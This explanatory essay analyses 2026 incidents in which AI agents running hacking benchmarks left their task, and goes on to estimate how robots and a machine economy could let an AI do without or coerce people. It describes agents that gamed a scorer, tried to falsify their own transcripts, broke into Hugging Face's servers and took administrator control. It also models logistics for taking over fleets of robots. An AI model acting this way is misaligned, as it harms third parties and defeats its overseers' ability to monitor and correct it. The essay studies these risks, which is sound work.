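Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

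### The test

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a target program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve secret data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. Agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do.

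About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI had therefore given many tasks with no legitimate solution to very persistent agents, some of which had enough budget to run for days.

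### From asking for help to attacking a company

On 8 July, agents found they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

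The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Most of what they did next was an attempt to get past this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using one, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

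The agents divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify their own transcripts or find out how the scorer worked. The agents set up mailboxes and rules about who could change shared files, and they added cryptographic signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The coordination didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

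The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier tests that might contain clues about the scorer. On 11 July one agent got access to data on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours took part.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could change its private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

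### Who noticed, and how it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those directing the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, about two days after the first agent got in.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data.

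Agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator control over part of the company's research infrastructure. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its staff stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. The company says that the agents did not affect its products or customer data.

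Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that there had been warnings for weeks. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, which they decided they didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal software service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

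OpenAI's monitoring had therefore partly worked. The staff who responded to the June alert expected to see hacking because they were looking at a hacking test, and the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

### What the agents were after

The evidence about motive comes mainly from the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Such text isn't a perfect guide to why a model does something, but it is much more than investigators usually have. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time:

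| Reason the agent gave (it could give several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Even so, the third row is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The agents' assigned goal was only to pass a test, but many of them still sought access and credentials because these might be useful, often without a clear use for them in mind.

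The agents' recorded reasons do not include survival. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ending their runs early, in experiments that could help only the others. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the rest that its credential no longer worked. The popular claim depends on a machine wanting to stay alive, whereas these agents seem to have cared more about the group's progress than their own continued operation. This may be partly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that.

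The transcripts show that agents often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept going but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, citing the ethical risk. Early press reports understated this awareness. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

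At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in falsifying them. About 7% succeeded in small trials, making the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is only mildly reassuring, because people use the same transcripts to find out what an agent did.

The independent investigation has weaknesses too. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They can't rule out that it misled them.

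### Anthropic, the UK tests and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Because an agent in a badly configured test can attack a real company while trying to follow its instructions, the incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of a motive to seize control.

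The UK's AISI reported on 122 runs of hacking tests in which agents had live internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. This figure is unusually helpful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. But hacking tests probably provoke more of this behaviour than office work does, so the rate shouldn't be applied to agents in general.

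The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past the controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public, but that there was no sign of patient records. The harm seems to have been slight, but the case is worrying because the website belonged to a government that had no part in testing the agent.

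These cases differ most clearly in coordination. The Medicare report describes one agent, whereas hundreds worked together against Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent working alone could not have done some of what the group achieved. They also cite AISI's incident report as evidence that agents from companies other than OpenAI have improvised message boards.

The agents mostly gained access and information. In the July attack they also gained computing power by using Hugging Face's servers and a cloud computer that somebody else had rented. These were real resources, but the agents held them only briefly and depended on the resources' owners not noticing.

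The July agents also showed a weak form of persistence. Individual runs ended, but their messages and files remained, and the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. A group of agents can evidently keep a project going after its first members have stopped, even if no agent copies its own weights.

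Detection was slow. OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after the agents in the July tests reached the internet, and nearly eight weeks after others had done so in May. Anthropic's disclosure came about three months after the earliest of its incidents. Stopping the July agents was easier than detecting them, and did not require outwitting a superintelligence. Hugging Face locked them out, and OpenAI ended the runs, deleted the accounts and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

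### Are the AIs "going rogue"?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, called the July attack a major warning shot in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one we get. On this view, the attack was an early form of something much more dangerous. The investigation supports the claim that the attack was an early form. Agents pooled their work, sought more access than they had a clear use for, tried to falsify records and carried on despite knowing they were out of bounds. An AI trying to take control would need to do all of these things.

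The argument that no further warning may come is weaker, because it presumably depends on later systems being able to hide or to win outright, and the July agents did neither. Their goal also gave them little reason to keep what they had taken after the test. Nobody knows how the same model would have behaved with a goal that never ended.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure in the incident, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. OpenAI's report confirms that it lost control of part of its research systems. The comparison with markets is speculation, though not unreasonable, since trading firms also connect software to systems that other people depend on.

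Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* argued in July that there had been no "Skynet moment", because the models were pursuing goals that the tests had set. That is a fair description of what the models were doing, but it doesn't rebut Bostrom's argument, since his paperclip machine also pursues the goal that people gave it. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the risk of extinction from AI belongs in the same category as an alien landing. The July attack doesn't refute him, because it came nowhere near threatening humanity's survival.

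In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make the most ambitious objection, that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. Such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to overpower everyone, yet unable to notice that carrying out its instructions literally had become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question the plan. In their view, language models can't do this because they are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the preceding text began, so what looks like rebellion is a result of the model's limited generality. Archer and Suhendra still think that AI poses risks.

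Some of the July evidence fits this account well. Agents spent days trying to pass impossible tests when a sensible person would have told the organisers the tests were broken. They organised a huge effort around a check they had only inferred from a paper. Many joined the attack without working out how it would help.

Other evidence fits Archer and Suhendra's claim badly. Agents questioned what they were doing, and one withdrew. Many also set aside their own assignments to help the group, which does not look like mindless literal execution. Archer and Suhendra could reply that an agent writing about its ethical doubts is only extending another plot. But then it's hard to see what a language model could do that would count as stepping back, and the claim can no longer be tested against transcripts.

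Their argument also depends on reflection leading to restraint, but a system might reconsider its goal and decide to keep it, as the orthogonality thesis allows. And if the July agents were not truly general, then an AI doesn't have to be truly general to take administrator control of another company's computers. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* objects to the word "rogue" because it exaggerates how human the machines are. It may well be a bad word, but a better one wouldn't change what Hugging Face had to repair.

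### What the reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how often agents act without permission, because they leave out some failures and the uneventful runs, which are much more common. The security company Manifold has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the reports fully explained the cause.

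There are probably many more such incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI rejects them, and its spokesman complained that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

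Several cases came to light late or by accident. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it added four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If a company can overlook a critical incident for that long, it may have missed others completely.

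More disclosure will also make the problem seem to be growing, whether or not it is. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but isn't sure. A year earlier, it might not have reported scripts that were never run.

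It can also be unclear whether an incident belongs in the count. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an autonomous agent that tried to get cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity, which blocked it. Related attacks obtained credentials at two other firms. An agent like that could be disobeying its developer or following a criminal's instructions, and the attack would look the same to the victim.

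It is hardest to infer from these incidents how a system that really wanted power would behave. People discovered the July agents because they crashed a service and left about 17,600 recorded actions at Hugging Face. A more capable system with a long-term goal would have good reason to avoid leaving such signs, so the lack of known hidden cases is weak evidence that there haven't been any. The July incident isn't good evidence that hidden cases exist, either.

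The independent investigation wasn't designed to settle this, as its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants outside researchers to examine both questions after serious incidents, and The Decoder reports that such work could take weeks or months. OpenAI has since started a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material, according to Inc. Russia.

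## Robots: how many there are, what they can do and how secure they are

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all their damage on computers. To use physical force without human helpers, an AI would need robots, and the popular claim is that it would take over the ones people have already built. Most robots in use today are vacuum cleaners and other household machines.

### What an AI would hold

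The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard counts. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that do one job in one place.

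Service robots do work such as carrying goods, cleaning floors and guiding visitors. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Sales of consumer robots reached about 34.2 million, up 37% on the year before. These figures cover one year's sales, not all the robots in use. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

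Drones are numerous too. The US aviation regulator lists more than 800,000, and Ukraine reported making about two million in 2024, although many flew only once. Driverless taxis are much rarer. In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled about 3,000 cars, roughly its whole fleet, to correct how their software responded to school buses. Chinese companies were running a few thousand more, and fleets have presumably grown since.

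The last three columns of this table are rough generalisations, and individual models differ a lot:

| Type | Number | Moves about? | Networked? | Time without human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use | Mostly not | Usually within the factory | Weeks or months, if parts keep arriving |
| Professional service robots | 250,000 sold in 2025 | Mostly, on flat floors | Usually | Days, if they can dock to charge |
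| Consumer robots | 34 million sold in 2025 | Yes, on floors or lawns | Often, through the maker's servers | Days, until they get stuck or fill up |
| Humanoids | Tens of thousands | Yes | Usually | A few hours |
| Small drones | Millions | Yes | To a controller, sometimes to the internet | About half an hour |
| Driverless taxis | Thousands | Yes, in mapped areas | Constantly | About a day |

The two largest groups of robots are industrial arms, which can lift a car door but are fixed in place on the production line, and robot vacuums, which move around a room but can't pick up a screwdriver.

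### How many humanoids there are

The robots in the popular story are humanoids, which could in principle use the same doors, stairs and tools as people. Counts vary widely. IFR puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, while Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000. The highest of the three figures is in the title of Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

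Much of the difference probably comes from how humanoids are defined. IFR's figure covers only robots taller than 140 cm, which excludes the Chinese company Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, which is about 130 cm tall. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) adds that IFR leaves out consumer and military humanoids.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a lower count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) cites another Chinese industry report that puts the figure above 40,000. Chinese trade groups have an interest in high numbers and may be counting machines that others leave out.

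Counterpoint's next count, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), put the total for the first nine months of 2026 at over 38,000. With the 16,000 for 2025, that makes about 54,000 humanoids. If the higher Chinese figures are right, the total could be closer to 100,000. Either way, there are at least 50 industrial robots for every humanoid.

Few of the humanoids do physical work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went into entertainment, research and collecting training data in the first half of 2026. Another 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total.

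Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to reach 1.2 million in 2030, but its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 now looks too high. Counterpoint expects a little over 50,000 in 2026, and shipments would have to more than double every year after that to reach 1.2 million in 2030. They roughly tripled in 2026, so this is conceivable, but factories and shops would have to find much more use for humanoids than they have so far.

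### A robot dog and a drone

To take over a robot, an AI would first have to work out how to connect to it and steer it. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports an August 2025 test of how much Anthropic's Claude models helped people do this. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, split at random into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long as the other on the tasks both completed, but neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

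Connecting to the robot was surprisingly hard. The team without Claude believed some wrong information it found online, abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks without people at the time, and it also got stuck trying to connect.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took an average of under 10 minutes over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

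Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot into the right position behind the ball but then knocked the ball about clumsily. People steering the robot by hand had managed to fetch the ball after some practice, because they could see it going off course and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it, so the robot was capable of the task.

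Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a similar pattern with a drone. Andon Labs divided the job of finding and following a person through an office into five tasks and tested 15 models on them in simulation. To pass a task, a model had to meet the standard set by software that Andon's staff had written with the help of coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed four of the five tasks at least once in ten simulations, but its average result met the standard on only three. On the task it never passed, building a three-dimensional model of the office from video, it scored about 47% of the standard.

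On a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than Andon's software did, but poor mapping spoiled the flight as a whole. The model couldn't get from room to room, and it once flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The test used a single office and a slow drone, so it provides little evidence about flying outdoors. It does suggest that drone control could improve suddenly once models get better at mapping.

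These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a language model can now learn to operate an unfamiliar robot much faster than a non-expert can. But both robots could already walk or fly, and the models only had to control where they went. The experiments didn't test whether a model can program a robot's hands for a task like stripping a wire.

### Work in factories and homes

To control hands, robot makers mostly use another kind of AI, the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Embodied AI*, a paper by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, explains why progress has been slower than with text. Developers need recordings of touch and movement, which are scarce, and data from one robot often doesn't suit another. The Chinese company Galbot uses separate models for grasping objects, navigation and shop work.

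MERICS also warns that videos of dancing or kickboxing humanoids are misleading, because the robots are usually following a program or controlled by a human operator. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, considers humanoids "only half as efficient as humans" in factories. A research director at Counterpoint said in December that factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept, though Galbot's pharmacy robots had moved from trials into daily use.

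Success rates from ordinary work are more informative than videos. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, placing over 99% of them correctly. That is about 72 parts an hour, so a 1% error rate would mean roughly seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. Staff can clear a jam caused by a misplaced part, but in a factory without staff a single jam could stop the line permanently.

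Household tasks vary more and are harder. In a 2025 contest that set 50 chores in simulated homes, the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Newer systems have probably improved on that, but chores are harder in a real kitchen than in a simulated one.

According to Anthropic's index of how well robots can do the tasks in American jobs, they can already do three-quarters of the physical ones, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3%. Price matters to the takeover argument because an AI can seize only the robots that people have bought. MERICS cites a Chinese broker's estimate that a humanoid robot pays for itself at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages. The average Chinese model costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A robot that works half as fast as a person would need to cost about 80,000 yuan, unless it worked two shifts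 a day.

### Security flaws

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker full control of several Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids and two robot dogs. The attacker had to be within wireless range, but an infected robot could infect others nearby without further human help. Makris and Finisterre said they had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

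They had shown that an infection could spread but had not demonstrated it. In December 2025, though, researchers at a security contest in Shanghai took over one humanoid through spoken commands and used it to infect a second that had no network connection. Keeping a robot offline therefore may not protect it from an infected robot nearby.

The Spanish company Alias Robotics audited a G1 in the same year and found that the robot sent data about its condition to outside servers every few minutes without notifying its owner. Its encryption also relied on keys that never changed. The auditors then installed an AI hacking agent on the robot and had it look for ways to attack the manufacturer's servers. This is close to what an AI trying to spread would do, although here people installed the agent and gave it the task.

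In a case from February 2026, a flaw in DJI's servers gave Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, access to about 7,000 robot vacuums belonging to other people in 24 countries, including live camera pictures. He found the flaw while using an AI coding assistant to work out how his own DJI vacuum communicated with the servers, because he wanted to steer it with a game controller. DJI said it had already discovered the problem in January, and it fixed the flaw with two automatic updates.

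DJI repaired thousands of vacuums within days because it could update them all remotely. Anyone who takes over such an update system can reach the devices just as easily, and the July agents showed that AI can get administrator control of another company's servers.

### How far one break-in could spread

Three companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, shipped about three-quarters of all humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026. An AI that got into one company's update servers might therefore reach a large share of the newest robots. Most major Chinese makers also rely on products from the American chipmaker Nvidia, so a flaw in a shared component could affect more than one brand. Exploiting such a flaw would not by itself give an AI control of the robots, because each maker adds its own software.

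Industrial robots are harder to reach as a group because they come from many manufacturers and factories have often kept them off the internet. This protection is weakening. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* lists the merging of office computing with the systems that run machinery among IFR's trends for the year. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) reports IFR's view that AI makes cybersecurity a greater challenge.

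Even an AI that controlled every industrial arm couldn't move them out of their factories. It could injure nearby workers or damage equipment, and it could stop production, which might give it leverage. Owners could cut the power and reinstall the software, but that would take time, and a stoppage in thousands of factories at once would be extremely expensive.

A person who is close enough can usually switch a robot off. During Anthropic's 2025 experiment in a warehouse, one team told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds and forgot that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and turned it off. A drone is harder to stop this way, and nobody will switch off a robot if they don't realise that anything is wrong.

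Fleets can also depend on people in ways that become obvious only during a failure. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many sent requests to remote staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. An AI that took over the fleet would have had to handle those requests as well as drive the cars.

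### Ten thousand humanoids for a week

Suppose an AI gains control of 10,000 humanoid robots, nearly a fifth of Counterpoint's total, and uses them around the clock for a week. If each battery lasts two hours, about what Unitree quotes for the G1, a robot walking at one metre per second can get about 7 km from its charger before it stops, or half that if it has to return.

If charging also takes two hours and each robot waits while its battery charges, only 5,000 robots can work at any moment. The fleet needs 5,000 charging points and 420,000 charges over the week. Swapping batteries is faster. UBTech has shown a humanoid that changes its own battery, and VietnamPlus' *Dự báo 2026* reports that AgiBot's A2 walked 106 km without a break thanks to quick swaps. If a swap takes three minutes, nearly the whole fleet can keep working, but this requires 10,000 spare batteries and about 820,000 swaps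 over the week, or more than one per second.

Assuming each battery holds 1 kWh, the fleet draws about 5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site can supply. Having chargers and spare batteries within reach is harder, because the robots are now scattered across theme parks, laboratories and shops.

Then robots start to fail. If breakdowns happen at a constant average rate and nobody repairs anything, the number still working after t hours of use is

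N(t) = 10,000 × e^(−t/m)

where m is the average number of working hours between breakdowns. With battery swaps, each robot works about 164 hours a week. The values of m below are invented, because makers rarely publish theirs:

| Hours between breakdowns (m) | Working after one week | After four weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 14 | 0 |
| 500 | 7,200 | 2,700 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 9,700 | 8,800 | 1,800 |

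Reasonably reliable robots could therefore work for a week without maintenance, and an AI that needed them for only a few days might not have to repair them. A year without maintenance would ruin even a very good fleet.

If m is 500, keeping all 10,000 robots running would take about 3,300 repairs a week. The robots could do little of this work themselves yet. According to MERICS, Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts, which is much of what repairing a humanoid involves. If each repair took four hours, the AI would need about 330 full-time technicians who either sided with it or didn't know who they were working for.

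## Estimates of the materials, energy and time a machine economy would need

An AI with 330 technicians to maintain its humanoids would still depend on people for almost everything else. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, each supplied by a long chain of mines, factories and repair crews. Before it could remove or ignore people, the AI would need machines that could do all of this work.

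### From quartz to a working server

The main chips in a server start as quartz, a common mineral. This table follows them to a data centre and leaves out many smaller steps:

| Stage | What happens | What people do there today |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Machines dig out quartz and crush it | Blast rock, repair diggers |
| Smelter | A furnace at about 2,000 °C turns quartz and carbon into silicon | Tend the furnace, replace its lining |
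| Refinery | A chemical plant removes nearly every foreign atom | Find leaks, replace pumps and valves |
| Wafer plant | Machines grow a large crystal and saw it into thin discs | Set up the machines, inspect the discs |
| Chip plant | Hundreds of steps over about three months build circuits on each disc | Diagnose faults, adjust and repair machines |
| Assembly | Machines and workers join the chips to memory, boards and coolers | Fit parts, plug in cables, test |
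| Data centre | The server receives power and cooling | Install it, replace failed parts, maintain the power lines |

Every stage has its own supply chains. The chip plant needs very pure gases and some of the most complicated machines anyone makes. The power lines need metal, and if the copper comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to keep that mine running.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated when AI could survive and keep growing if every person died. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them.

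The number of people an AI would need depends on which supporting workers one includes. Technicians in chip plants have to eat, so the count also includes the farmers who feed them. Once a robot does a technician's job, the AI no longer needs the farm labor that fed that technician, so the total could fall faster than the number of technicians.

### How long would AI need people?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives a median estimate of 50 years for self-sufficient AI. He puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years.

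Lee bases his estimate largely on how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need maintenance and earn little on each delivery.

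He also expects automation to stop just short of complete in most jobs. A fixed robot might do 99% of a task cheaply while a person carries parts to it and repairs it. Replacing that person would require a far more versatile machine and add very little output, so companies may not bother. The remaining jobs are also spread around the world, in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles.

Much of the knowledge these jobs require isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of specialists know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could relearn it by reading and by trial and error.

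They also disagree about what holds humanoids back. Lee thinks current robots lack the hands, durability and efficiency of a human body. Cotra suspects their "brains" are the bigger problem, and Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, agrees with her. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid hooks on a cable, so a machine under skilled control may not need a very good hand. That is a good answer on dexterity but not on durability, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is a poor worker however well an AI controls it.

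### Keeping people at work

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that a truly intelligent machine would see that destroying the industry it depends on would be self-defeating. This is a strong argument against early extinction, at least for an AI that wants to keep operating, but a weak one against takeover. An AI could keep its human workers alive without leaving them in charge, as in Thompson's model of an AI that taxes people.

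Such an AI could use payment or threats to get people to work for it until robots could replace them. The sympathetic review *Thoughts on AI 2027* questions why a superintelligence would hurry to build humanoids when there are "already billions of human-shaped things that can follow instructions". Cotra describes workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces. An AI would direct their every movement through the earpieces, so they would need no special training. Lee accepts that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

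Like the technicians repairing its humanoids, they might not know they were working for an AI. The AI would find it harder to threaten tens of millions of people, who could stop the power stations if they acted together. This leverage shrinks as robots spread. Cotra says that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

### Ten doublings

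How long the dependence lasts therefore turns partly on how fast robots multiply. If their number doubles at a steady pace,

time = doubling time × log₂(growth factor)

Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, or about a thousandfold. They would turn the roughly 54,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's counts into about 55 million, a workforce of the size Cotra has in mind. Reaching a billion would take about four more doublings.

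| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 years | 50 years |
| About 8 years | About 80 years |

Two of these rates come from actual production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that output has recently doubled every six months for humanoids and about every eight years for robotic arms. They don't trust the first figure to predict future growth, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The second describes a mature market in which demand, not manufacturing, limits growth. A machine economy could presumably grow faster than robotic arm output has, but might grow more slowly than humanoid output.

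Wear matters as well. Suppose that for every robot in service, factories build b new ones a year, and that a robot lasts L years on average. The doubling time in years is then

0.69 / (b − 1/L)

If b is 1 and robots never wear out, their number doubles in about eight months. If they last two years, doubling takes about 17 months. If they last one year, the fleet never grows, because every new robot replaces a worn-out one. Lee's concern about repairs therefore also applies to how fast the fleet can grow.

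### How fast an automated economy could grow

Robots also need factories, and the factories need steel, machine tools and electricity. Binder calculated how fast all of these could grow together if machines did all the work. Economists call this growth an industrial explosion if each round helps produce a faster or larger one.

A version with a single industry shows the method. For every dollar of yearly output, let a be the cost of the materials it uses up, w the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k the value of the machines and buildings that produce it. If the owners reinvest everything else, the economy grows at the rate

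g = (1 − a − w) / k

With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.1 for w and 0.5 for k, g is 0.8 a year, and output doubles in about ten months. Real economies grow much more slowly because people consume most of what they produce and because new factories would have no one to staff them.

Binder's technical series, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, does this for about 400 industries at once, using US government tables for 2017 that list what each industry buys from every other. It adds robots at $30,000 each, the computers to run them, costlier mining, and delays of six months for buildings. The doubling times are:

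| | Factories at emergency pace | Factories running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
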